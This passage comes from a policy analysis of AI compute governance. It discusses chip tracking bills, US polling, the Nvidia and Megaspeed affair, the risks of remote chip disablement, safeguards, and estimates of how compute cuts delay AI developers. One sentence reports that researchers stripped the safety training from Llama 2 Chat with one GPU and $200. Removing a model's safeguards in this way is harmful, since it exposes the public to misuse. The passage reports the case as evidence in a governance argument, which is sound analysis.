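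The comparison with the Clipper chip is weak in several respects. The Clipper chip gave officials access to what people said, whereas a location check reveals only roughly where a chip is. The Clipper chip was for telephones that anyone might buy, while current proposals concern data-centre processors, most of which belong to a few very large companies. Buyers who disliked the Clipper chip could use encryption software instead, often at little or no cost, but there is no similarly cheap substitute for 10,000 Nvidia processors.

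The modern proposals are also harder to accept because a tracking law would be compulsory for exporters, whereas the escrow standard was voluntary, as NIST (1994) stressed. Companies could ignore the Clipper chip and wait for it to fail. They have more reason to fight a tracking law before it passes, because they couldn't ignore it afterwards.

A measure can lose acceptance abroad because of what people believe it does or might do later. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. CSIS notes that the regulator relied on claims, which it attributed to American experts, that the chips could be used to track users or could be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoor.

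Narrow designs may help with this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by supporters of the bill, points to a clause under which the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or any other feature that hinders the chip's function. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy replies that the Senate version also told two departments to study ways of modifying illegally acquired chips. As a sign of where such a study could lead, it cites a January 2024 report by RAND, a US research organisation, which proposed chips that need a renewable licence to keep running. So even a narrow bill may fail to reassure opponents if it provides for a study of broader powers. Removing the study would make the bill's limits more believable, but it would slow the response if location checks alone proved too weak.

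### What the polls show

American polls generally find more support than opposition for restrictions on technology sales to China, but the margin depends heavily on the question. The most specific figures come from *Export Control Toplines* (2026), a survey by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which advocates AI regulation. Verasight's *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* reports an earlier survey with a more general question.

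| Survey | Sample | Subject of the question | For | Against | Undecided or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,023 likely voters, ±3.9 points | Chip Security Act: checks on exported chips and reports of diversion | 60% | 15% | 24% |
| Same | Same | MATCH Act: the same equipment rules for allied companies as for US ones | 63% | 14% | 23% |
| Same | Same | AI OVERWATCH Act: stronger congressional oversight of chip exports | 66% | 13% | 21% |
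| Verasight, April 2025 | 1,000 adults, ±3.5 points | Policies that restrict China's access to critical technologies, such as AI | 40% | 17% | 44% |

These results don't show that support rose from 40% to over 60% in 14 months, because the polls offered different answers. Verasight let respondents say they neither approved nor disapproved, and 44% did. AIPI offered only support, opposition and "not sure". It also described each bill's purpose without mentioning drawbacks such as lost sales, security flaws or friction with allies. Most respondents had probably not heard of the bills before, so many were reacting to a one-sentence description.

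AIPI also asked which goal should have priority for advanced chips: helping American companies sell more and compete abroad, or "Restricting sales when needed to protect U.S. national security". Respondents preferred the second by 64% to 25%. Because that option included the words "when needed", they did not have to judge when restrictions are needed, which is what the political dispute is mostly about.

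Even so, opposition to the bills was low. If everyone who was unsure about the Chip Security Act had opposed it, supporters would still have led by 60% to 39%. Majorities of Republicans (68%), Democrats (57%) and independents (54%) were in favour. A politician who backs the bill therefore runs little risk of angering voters, though that doesn't mean voters would punish one who opposes it.

Other surveys find that people want both restrictions and trade. OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026) reports that seven in ten Americans want to bar US companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China, and that 58% oppose higher tariffs on Chinese goods. American Compass, a conservative think tank, found overwhelming opposition to selling China the most advanced chips. But 66% of its respondents also wanted President Trump to seek a deal for closer economic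 cooperation, while 12% preferred a hard line that would separate the two economies further. Support for a chip ban might fall if China made lifting the ban a condition of such a deal, but we can't tell from either result by how much.

There is much less polling on compute regulation itself, such as whether cloud companies should check their customers or data centres should report their size. The nearest substitute is Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, which found in April 2026 that most American voters would accept stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Because that question concerned AI rules in general, inferring support for any particular hardware measure from it would be risky. None of these surveys covers the people in Malaysia, the Netherlands or China whom the measures also affect.

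### From the GAIN AI Act to the Megaspeed affair

Congress's treatment of chip bills shows how quickly acceptance can change. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, promoted the GAIN AI Act, which would have required companies to offer AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. The act was considered for that year's defence bill, but Nvidia, backed by the White House, led a successful lobbying effort to have it removed. Banks later claimed that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to do this. In December 2025 the administration also agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

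A year later, Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the new defence bill: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December 2026. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the talks. At that point, Congress had not released the final text or voted on it.

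Between the two decisions, according to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026. They report that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed its directors to do so. By their account, on the day he returned, the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer.

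Other parts of the story are allegations. The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that the former executive was a Chinese intelligence asset, but no court has tested that conclusion in the events that Lau and colleagues describe. Megaspeed also faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Its place on the Entity List shows that the government considers it a risk, which is a lower standard than proof of a crime. The Times also reported that Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said that the department had followed proper procedure, and the order of events doesn't prove that the lawyers caused the transfer.

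The allegations had political effects before anyone had proved them. Members of both parties criticised how the administration had policed chip sales, and Huang's reinstatement added momentum to their push for new restrictions, according to Lau and colleagues. Nvidia also changed course on chip tracking. An industry group it belongs to had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November the company said it would require some cloud customers outside the US to run software that can locate its processors.

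Other events in the same weeks as the scandal may also have helped turn a rejected policy into an accepted one. On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. On 19 November a House committee chairman released the records of chip approvals for Chinese buyers, including companies that the Pentagon now lists as linked to China's military. The bills had also been in preparation for months. It is therefore unclear whether the scandal decided the outcome or only brought it forward.

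The bills, which would ban sales or require tracking, also differ from the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority. So Congress didn't simply change its mind about the same text.

AIPI's survey found majority public support for all three bills in June 2026, more than four months before the scandal broke, but that support hadn't been enough to get them passed. What changed in the autumn seems to have been that a few congressional leaders became more willing to act against Nvidia's wishes, and Nvidia became less able to stop them.

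An assessor who rated these measures politically impossible in December 2025 would have been wrong within a year, and rating them secure now could be just as wrong. If the bills pass, the Commerce Department will have to write and enforce the detailed rules, under a president who helped to restore Huang to his post. Nvidia's new cooperation might also fade after the hearings. An acceptability rating should therefore include a date, the people whose refusal would block the measure, and the events that might change their minds. Drafting a measure before it has enough support can also be worthwhile, as it was with the three bills, which were ready when the opportunity came.

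### Acceptance and legitimacy

A measure can be widely accepted and still be unfair. Its legitimacy depends on whether the people subject to it had a say, whether the government gave them reasons, and whether they can challenge decisions that harm them. Polls and votes in the United States can't show whether a measure is legitimate for people elsewhere. Under the rule of November 2026, a data centre in Malaysia or Brazil may need a US licence to obtain advanced chips, but Malaysians and Brazilians can't vote in American elections.

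Many poorer countries fear that they will be left without enough computing power to develop their own AI. Bernabei and colleagues cite a United Nations advisory body that proposed shared access to computing power as a remedy. A control that raises the price of chips or delays their delivery could harm these countries even though they have done nothing to provoke it. The same can happen inside the United States, where customer checks might most burden lawful users with family or business ties to China, a group too small to affect the results of a national poll.

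Unfair treatment sometimes reduces acceptance. For example, a government that feels ignored may refuse to admit inspectors. But this happens only if those affected have something to withhold. A small country that makes no chips, hosts no large data centres and buys little from Nvidia can't block a measure, so an assessor has to ask separately whether the measure treats it fairly.

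## What harm could a measure do, even if it works?

A measure can cause harm when it works, when it breaks down, or when someone uses it for a different purpose. The remedies differ, so an assessor has to work out how each harm would arise.

### How each kind of harm arises

Reports to a regulator can leak, and they may cover training runs as well as the location and size of clusters. Sastry and colleagues point out that AI developers share some details of their training runs with only a few employees. A rival that obtained those details could learn how much it would have to invest to match a model.

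Adding a mechanism to a chip also gives attackers a new target. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a secure processor between an AI chip and the outside world. The paper acknowledges that the processor would add complexity and have extensive access to the chip, but argues that its encryption and sealed enclosure would block other attacks that work today. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy worries that chipmakers would sell the same design in the United States, so a flaw in a feature meant for exports could expose American government and military systems.

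Lawful users lose out because officials can't easily see what a chip is doing. Officials usually have to sort users by country, company or amount of compute instead, so they restrict some harmless research. A fixed compute threshold that affects only a few companies today will affect many more as ordinary AI work uses more compute.

Buyers who can't get American chips, or don't trust them, have a reason to pay for alternatives. SIA (2026), the American chip industry's trade association, warns that untested security mandates could damage trust in its members' products. It has an interest in saying so, but Sastry and colleagues also expect controls to encourage a separate supply chain, which would eventually weaken governments' control over chips.

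| Harm | Typical path | Arises mainly from | Who bears it | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy or trade secrets | Records leak, or officials misuse them | Failure or misuse | AI developers, cloud customers | No, once others have the information |
| New security weakness | Attackers exploit the added mechanism | Failure | Chip owners and people who rely on them | Often, if a software update can fix it |
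| Abuse of a power to disable chips | A government cuts off chips for unrelated reasons | Misuse | Mostly foreign users | Chips can restart, but trust may not return |
| Concentration of power | A few bodies decide who may compute | Success or misuse | Smaller states and firms, citizens | With difficulty, because those in power can resist |
| Lost benefits | Lawful users can't get chips or give up trying | Success | Researchers, businesses, their customers | Partly, since access can resume but the lost time is gone |
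| Retaliation | The targeted state restricts its own exports | Success | Firms and consumers in both countries | Often, by agreement |
| Demand for rival suppliers | Buyers finance alternatives | Success | Existing chipmakers, later the regulating states | Rarely, once rivals have invested |

Better engineering can prevent failures and legal limits can prevent misuse, but neither does much about the harm a measure causes when it works as intended. Officials can reduce that harm only by applying the measure to fewer people or chips. Engineering can even increase the danger of misuse. For example, a lock that no owner can remove works against smugglers, but it also leaves lawful owners unprotected from an abusive regulator.

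Repealing a measure doesn't always undo its effects. A government can repeal a reporting rule quickly, but it can't take back secrets that have already leaked. Features built into a chip last as long as the chip does, wherever it is and whoever owns it.

### Concentration of power

Governing compute gives somebody more control over a resource that economies increasingly need. Sastry and colleagues warn that companies may try to influence the regulator for their own benefit. They add that centralised power has often entrenched inequality, suppressed dissent and led to bad economic decisions.

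They also describe control over computation as fairly widely distributed. That is true of computing in general but much less true of AI, where five companies own most of the capacity. A new rule may therefore move power from companies to a government without making it more concentrated overall. An assessor should ask who would gain power, who would lose it, and which of them voters or courts can hold to account.

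Rules can also strengthen individual companies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that if one firm owns the technology that every chip must contain, its competitors and foreign governments will depend on it. The paper recommends open standards and a patent system like the one for medicines. A developer would have exclusive rights for a limited period, after which other manufacturers could make compatible parts.

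Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that would start a large training run only after several parties had approved it, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. Dividing control in this way would prevent any one party from starting a dangerous run alone, but it would also let any one party block a useful run.

### A remote power to disable exported chips

Suppose the United States required exported AI chips to carry a digital licence that its regulator renewed every three months. In the version that Sastry and colleagues describe, the chipmaker could administer the renewals, and a chip without a valid licence would slow down or stop. The regulator could therefore disable a smuggled chip by withholding its renewal, even if the smuggler had disconnected the chip to block a shutdown command.

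There is no track record from which to estimate the risks. *'Kill switch'* (Sharma, 2026) reports no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel has acknowledged remotely disabling commercial chips over an export violation. Nvidia denies that its chips have kill switches. The likelihood of each harm therefore has to be judged from how the measure is designed and who would control it.

A measure could disable chips that are being used lawfully. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small locks across each chip. It accepts that faulty locks could stop lawful use, but expects standard design methods to reduce this risk. Officials could also flag the wrong chips. Suppose smugglers have diverted 1% of a million exported chips, and the regulator's checks catch 90% of these in a year but wrongly flag 0.5% of the rest. The regulator would disable 9,000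 diverted chips and 4,950 lawful ones, so more than a third of the disabled chips would be lawful. This harm is likely, but an appeals process could reverse most of it.

A failure that affects all chips at once would be much worse. If the licensing system broke down or an attacker stole the key that signs the licences, a million chips might stop working together. A 1% chance of this each year means an average loss of 10,000 chips a year, about twice the number of false alarms. But the average understates the harm, because a million chips would be hard to replace, whereas the owner of one wrongly disabled chip can rent another.

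The severity also depends on what the chips are used for. Nvidia lists CT scanners and air-traffic radar among the uses of its graphics processors, but it is describing its products in general. A scheme limited to data-centre chips wouldn't switch off the processor inside a scanner, though it could affect a hospital that analyses its scans in a data centre. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns of danger to life if such systems have no backup.

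Some designs make failures permanent. Petrie and colleagues describe an enclosure that blows microscopic fuses in the chip when it detects tampering. A false alarm would destroy the chip, whereas a regulator can restore a licence it withheld by mistake.

**Misuse.** A government could withhold renewals to win a trade dispute or hurt a foreign competitor. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disablement because of this leverage. A threat alone might be enough to make a country give in if its banks and hospitals depend on the chips. The likelihood of misuse depends on who is in office, so an assessment made under one president may not hold under the next.

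Petrie and colleagues would require several authorised parties to sign any change to a chip's rules. With five parties and four signatures required, no government could impose a restriction alone. But if the chips also needed four signatures every three months to keep running, any two parties could shut them down by refusing to sign. Another of their proposals would solve this by letting owners return at any time to a permanently approved set of minimal rules, such as a limit on cluster size. But smugglers could do the same, so diverted chips would still work in small clusters.

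Even if the system never failed and nobody abused it, foreign buyers would depend on Washington's approval every three months. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites the researcher Lennart Heim, who expects that a remote off-switch could deter buyers even in allied countries. Such a loss of sales seems likely, and it would hurt American chipmakers first. It would also be hard to reverse, because a rival could use its extra sales to develop better chips, which it would still have after the United States repealed the requirement.

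An appeals process and backup capacity would help with false alarms but not with a shared failure or the loss of buyers. Sastry and colleagues conclude that remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

Congress has become more cautious about modifying chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), like the Senate version, would have ordered a study of ways to do so. Congressman Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version offered for the defence bill, omits the study. It specifies that the bill doesn't require a kill switch, but it doesn't ban one, since it also leaves the Commerce Department's other enforcement powers intact.

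### Five safeguards and what they cost

Sastry and colleagues proposed five safeguards in 2024. Much of the work since then has been legislative drafting, so there is more evidence about what politicians will accept than about what works. Huizenga's text is the most detailed example. The final version may differ, although Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bills changed only minimally.

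**Leaving out small-scale and non-AI computing** protects ordinary users' privacy and spares most of the economy. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was a high-end data-centre AI chip. But this exemption also misses some dangerous uses that need little hardware. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat model with one graphics processor and $200. Customers have also connected large numbers of gaming cards to train AI, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. The 2025 bill covered too much because its product categories included the RTX 4090, a gaming card, as PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high-end GPUs* pointed out. Huizenga's version exempts chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres.

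Privacy-preserving methods can limit the harm, because a regulator that collects less information has less to leak or misuse. Sastry and colleagues suggest checking only the largest cloud customers, and they hope that chips will one day be able to report only whether a computation followed the rules. If a chip reported a violation, an investigator would still have to find out what happened and who was responsible.

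The harm a measure could do depends partly on what data it collects. Bernabei and colleagues would limit collection to items such as snapshots of a model's weights, or whether its training exceeded a compute threshold. An unprotected copy of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would expose one of the developer's most valuable secrets, while the threshold answer reveals very little. Huizenga's text would make confidentiality and cybersecurity priorities whenever the requirements are later strengthened, but it doesn't prescribe a method. A BIS rule of November 2026 requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China and certain other countries to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

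**Advance controls can be limited to the largest harms.** Governments usually penalise harm after it happens, through fines for example. Sastry and colleagues would reserve advance controls for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards, such as catastrophes and some threats to national security. This would reduce lost benefits and limit the growth of central power, but regulators would have to tolerate smaller, preventable harms. It also depends on a strict reading of "national security", a term broad enough to justify almost any control. Huizenga's text would let officials vary the requirements by region and company according to the risk that chips will be diverted, rather than the harm they could do if they were.

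**Officials should review the controls at least once a year.** Reviews let them drop rules that no longer achieve anything, for example because buyers can get equivalent chips elsewhere. But reviews also make rules less predictable and give lobbyists regular opportunities to press for changes. In March 2026 the Commerce Department announced a tiered licensing system and withdrew it little more than a week later after objections from the AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. Although unscheduled, the reversal left buyers with the same uncertainty that reviews can create. Huizenga's text provides for a reassessment within two years and then annually for three more. It would also let officials waive the requirements if these placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. Waivers would limit the gains to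 rival suppliers, but using them freely could leave little of the measure in force.

**Legal limits and procedures mainly guard against misuse.** Sastry and colleagues recommend legal limits on what regulators may demand, along with public consultation, whistleblower protection and court review. These safeguards take time, which buyers can use to stockpile chips. BIS avoided this problem in November 2026 by making its rule effective on the day of issue, but companies then had no chance to challenge the published text before it applied. Huizenga's text is slower because it provides for public consultation and allows a year to complete the final rule.

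### Does irreversible harm deserve extra weight?

Assessors often multiply the severity of a harm by its likelihood. By that method, a 1% chance of losing 100 counts the same as a certain loss of 1. The result can be misleading if officials could learn more before committing.

Suppose a measure has a 90% chance of producing a benefit of 10 and a 10% chance of doing harm of 60, and that nobody can undo it. Adopting it now gives a positive average result of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3. Waiting would give a better result if a one-year pilot would reveal whether the measure is harmful and the delay would reduce the benefit from 10 to 9. Officials would then adopt it only if it were safe, for an average of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

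Suppose they could instead adopt the measure immediately and cancel it after a year if it proved harmful, limiting the harm to 6. With the same 10% chance of harm, the average would be 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 6 = 8.4, and they would have no reason to wait. Economists call the benefit of being able to change course option value, and the simple average for adopting the irreversible measure omits it.

Waiting helps only if officials learn something from it, though. A pilot might reveal technical faults in a system for disabling chips, but not how a future government would use it in a crisis. People can also imagine almost any policy leading to catastrophe, so extra weight should go to harms when someone can plausibly explain how they would happen, for example through the theft of a signing key that controls every chip.

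The same reasoning applies to doing nothing. Petrie and colleagues argue that preventing violations in advance would be especially valuable if AI became so powerful that nobody could recover from a violation or punish it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, is sceptical of absolute control over AI but accepts that free societies have a legitimate interest in limiting catastrophic misuse. Delay can also remove options because new chips have long lead times. Governments can keep those options open by funding research and prototypes, which give nobody power over chips already in use.

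An assessor therefore also has to ask how likely, severe and reversible the harms would be without the measure. Suppose, for illustration, that without any measure there is a 2% chance of an irreversible AI catastrophe, and that a disabling power would itself add a 0.5% chance of an equally bad one. If the power removed a tenth of the original risk, the total would rise to 2.3%. If it removed half, the total would fall to 1.5%. It would have to remove more than a quarter to reduce the total. Nobody knows the real figures, but supporters and opponents could at least argue about the same question: whether the measure would prevent more risk than it adds.

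The realistic alternative to a disabling power may also be a cruder measure rather than no measure. Petrie and colleagues point out that a government could allow only licensed cloud companies to buy powerful chips and make them monitor their customers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that if the United States could locate and deactivate diverted chips, it might keep selling to countries it would otherwise cut off. A disabling power could mean less surveillance and fewer lost benefits than those alternatives if the government gave up the cruder controls in return. The same paper says governments will probably want several layers of protection, so they might well keep both.

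## How can the expected impact be estimated?

To find out whether a measure prevents more risk than it adds, an assessor has to trace its effects from the rule to the harm. The measure works only if the rule covers compute that matters, sellers and buyers comply, and the target can't replace everything it loses. The drop in usable compute must then make the target's AI systems less capable, and that loss of capability must reduce or delay some harm. The effect can shrink at every step, and evidence about one step is rarely evidence about the next.

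| Step | What an assessor has to find out | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compute covered | How much of the target's supply the rule reaches | Sales records, chip specifications, cloud contracts |
| Compliance | How much of that supply actually stops | Audits, seizures, resale prices |
| Substitution | How much the target replaces from other sources | Rival chipmakers' output, rental contracts |
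| Usable compute | What the target can still run | Data-centre surveys, developers' own statements |
| AI capability | What the target can't build, or builds later | Test scores compared with training compute |
| Harm | Which attacks, accidents or military gains don't happen, or happen later | Incident records, threat assessments, forecasts |

Suppose a rule covers 80% of a developer's supply, sellers comply for three-quarters of that, and the developer replaces half of what it loses. Its compute falls by 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5, or 30%. This is less than half of the rule's coverage, even though no step failed badly.

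Most published figures stop at substitution or usable compute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Chinese factories could not match the computing power of three million exported H200s before 2028 or 2029. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will make 1–2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Both figures measure compute. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that the H200s would help Chinese labs close the gap with American models, but that claim is about capability and needs separate evidence.

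Critics of export controls also often cite early indicators without measuring the later effect on production. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no evidence that the controls had hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. This shows that they were trying to find substitutes, but not how many chips they later produced.

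### From lost compute to lost time

A simple formula converts a loss of compute into a delay. Suppose that without the measure a developer would now have just enough compute to train a system with a certain ability, and that the measure leaves it with 1/k of that amount. Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for the same ability by a factor of g each year, while the developer's own compute grows by a factor of c each year. After t years the shortfall has shrunk from k to k / (g × c)^t, and the developer can train the system once this reaches 1. Solving for t gives:

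delay = ln k / (ln g + ln c) years

If k is 10, g is 3 and the developer's compute doesn't grow (c is 1), the delay is 2.30 / 1.10, or 2.1 years. If the developer doubles its compute every year (c is 2), the delay falls to 1.3 years.

Even a developer with a fixed budget gets more compute over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing power per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which would make the delay 1.7 years. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If a developer managed that growth despite the measure, the delay would be only ten months.

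Because the formula uses logarithms, cutting a developer's compute to a hundredth delays it only twice as long as cutting it to a tenth. The 30% loss in the earlier example makes k about 1.43, which gives a delay of about four months if g is 3 and c is 1.

### How fast does the compute requirement fall?

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimated this rate for image recognition. Training a model to match the best image classifier of 2012 took 44 times fewer operations in 2019 than in 2012, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Estimates for language models are higher, but they differ so much that the choice of g can affect the estimated impact more than the details of the measure do.

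The most widely used figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to predict text equally well fell roughly threefold a year. This means it halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. The study covers only pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and not later improvements such as fine-tuning.

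In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put the results of 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, they had to know how much capability extra compute adds when the algorithms stay the same. Only three families of Meta's Llama models, 12 models in total, gave them enough data. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, but the results range from no fall to a fiftyfold one, depending mainly on which Llama family they used.

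The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, found much higher rates of algorithmic progress for models released between 2023 and 2025. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked how the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each of a series of capability levels fell over time. The median fall across levels was 16-fold per year, and an average using weights the author chose was about 60-fold.

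| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Range | Delay if k = 10 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.8× to 5.3× | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 1× to 50× | 1.3 years |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 2× to 200× | 0.8 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 2× to 200× | 0.6 years |

The range in the last two rows is the author's 80% interval around an overall judgement of 20×. Across that range, the delay could be from five months to more than three years.

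MIRI's results for single capability levels range from a twofold to a 30,000-fold fall a year. One critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this range as a sign that the method was unreliable, and blamed two inefficient models that had made the starting points too high. When the author removed them, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew that part of the objection. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks. Even so, the critic's own forecast for the following year implied a fall of about 13-fold.

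Other evidence suggests a lower rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several estimates and finds that efficiency gains in running models, once adjusted for cheaper hardware, are close to the pre-training rate in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece, gives an estimate of about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. At 10×, losing nine-tenths of its compute delays a developer by one year. A rate of 10× seems a reasonable central value for a developer that is following others, as long as the assessor also reports results for 3× and 60×.

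Researchers disagree partly because they measure different kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match something another developer has already achieved. Frontier progress is the improvement in the world's best systems that comes from better algorithms. Catching up is often easier, since a follower knows that the goal is possible and may be able to copy methods or learn from the leader's models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and found that training compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models. Below the frontier, they found that the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold among major developers alone.

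The estimate for an export control aimed at a country that is behind should use a catch-up rate, because that country can copy developers that are ahead. A lower rate is more suitable for a treaty that limits every developer, which leaves nobody ahead to copy. The effect of the same tenfold cut could plausibly last two years under the treaty and less than one under the export control.

Over longer periods, any of these rates would undermine hardware measures. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that regulators would have to keep lowering their compute thresholds, and that controls would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. One H100 running at full speed for a year performs about 3 × 10^22 operations, 1/3,200 of the 10^26 threshold in the former US reporting rule. The compute requirement would fall by that factor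 in a little over seven years at 3× a year, or about three years at 16×.

### What the formula leaves out

Developers divide their compute among training runs, experiments and serving customers, and they can change the shares. Suppose a developer normally uses 20% of its compute for its largest run. After a tenfold cut in its total compute, it could raise that share to 60%, so the run would shrink by a factor of only 3.3. At g = 3, the delay would then be 1.1 years instead of 2.1. The developer would run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers, a loss that a formula about a single training run leaves out.

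The formula also treats k as a single number, although a measure may slow the growth of compute as well as reduce its level. If a developer's compute would grow fivefold a year without restrictions but only doubles with them, the shortfall grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. A tenfold shortfall becomes 25-fold after a year, and with g = 3 the delay for a new system rises from 1.3 to 1.8 years. Such measures look weak at first, and testing them fairly takes several years of data.

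The value of g may also differ between large and small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the main advances in language models saved far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. At 10^16 operations, all the advances together may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20. At the scale of 2023, switching from an older design to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, would alone have cut it by a factor of 352. A developer with very little compute may therefore gain less from new algorithms than the formula suggests, and so wait longer. Epoch AI cautions that the experiments behind this result used at most 10^18 operations, so the large savings are extrapolations.

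The measure can also change g. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules of the time, and made up for the weaker hardware with efficient models and software. If this kind of pressure raised g from 3 to 4, a delay of 2.1 years would fall to 1.7 years. The measure could also lower g, because developers need compute to test new ideas.

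A loss of capability can be expressed as a lower benchmark score as well as a delay. Mertens and colleagues estimate that a model that would have scored 70% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, would score about 51% if trained with a tenth of the compute. This is an average, and two models from the same company can differ more than fortyfold in how efficiently they use compute, so a single impressive model trained on few chips is poor evidence about the effect of a measure.

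Averages can also hide sudden changes. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of the language model GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when their scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way tests are scored. If the jumps are real, a small cut in compute near one could prevent a dangerous ability entirely for a while, and a large cut elsewhere might make little difference.

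### Capability without the training compute

Distributed training splits a training run between several sites. This can let developers avoid a rule, although it doesn't reduce the compute they need. If a rule applied only to sites with more than 750 H100s, for example, a developer could use 3,000 chips across five sites of 600 each, and none of the sites would be covered. Ansari notes that software which recognises AI training from its power use and network traffic becomes less accurate when the work is spread over several cloud providers. Distributed training is also less efficient, because the sites have to exchange data over slower connections than those inside one building.

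Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher" model, a technique called distillation. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with only 3% of the teacher's training compute. A saving that large would more than offset a tenfold cut in compute, but DistilBERT was a small model and the result may not carry over to the largest ones. Distillation helps followers more than leaders because it requires access to the outputs of an existing teacher. Chip controls can't restrict that access, but the companies that own the leading models can limit it by refusing suspicious customers.

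Anyone can download an open-weight model, so people who only want to use one need no training compute. Their delay is the time until a developer releases an open-weight model with the ability they need. A chip measure affects that time only if it slows the developers who publish such models.

### Why compute for running models may matter more

A downloaded model still needs chips to run. Answering one question takes very little compute compared with training, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that running a widely used system can take several orders of magnitude more compute in total than training it.

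If two countries have the same model but one has a tenth of the other's compute for running it, that country can serve a tenth as many users or run a tenth as many automated programmers. More efficient software would help both countries, so this ratio would stay the same however fast efficiency improved. In training, by contrast, efficiency gains eventually let a country with less compute reach any fixed level of ability. A lasting shortage of chips could therefore limit how widely a country uses AI for much longer than it limits how good the country's best model is.

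The compute used to run a model also increasingly affects what the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes methods that improve a trained model's results by using more compute when it answers. A developer short of chips may therefore have to offer customers a weaker setting than it used in a published test.

How much hardware restrictions reduce a harm depends on how many copies of an AI model the harm requires. A state that wants AI throughout its armed forces or economy needs a great many, while a criminal may need only one. MIRI cites research in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each, and no plausible rise in chip prices would make that prohibitive.

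### How far behind are open and Chinese models?

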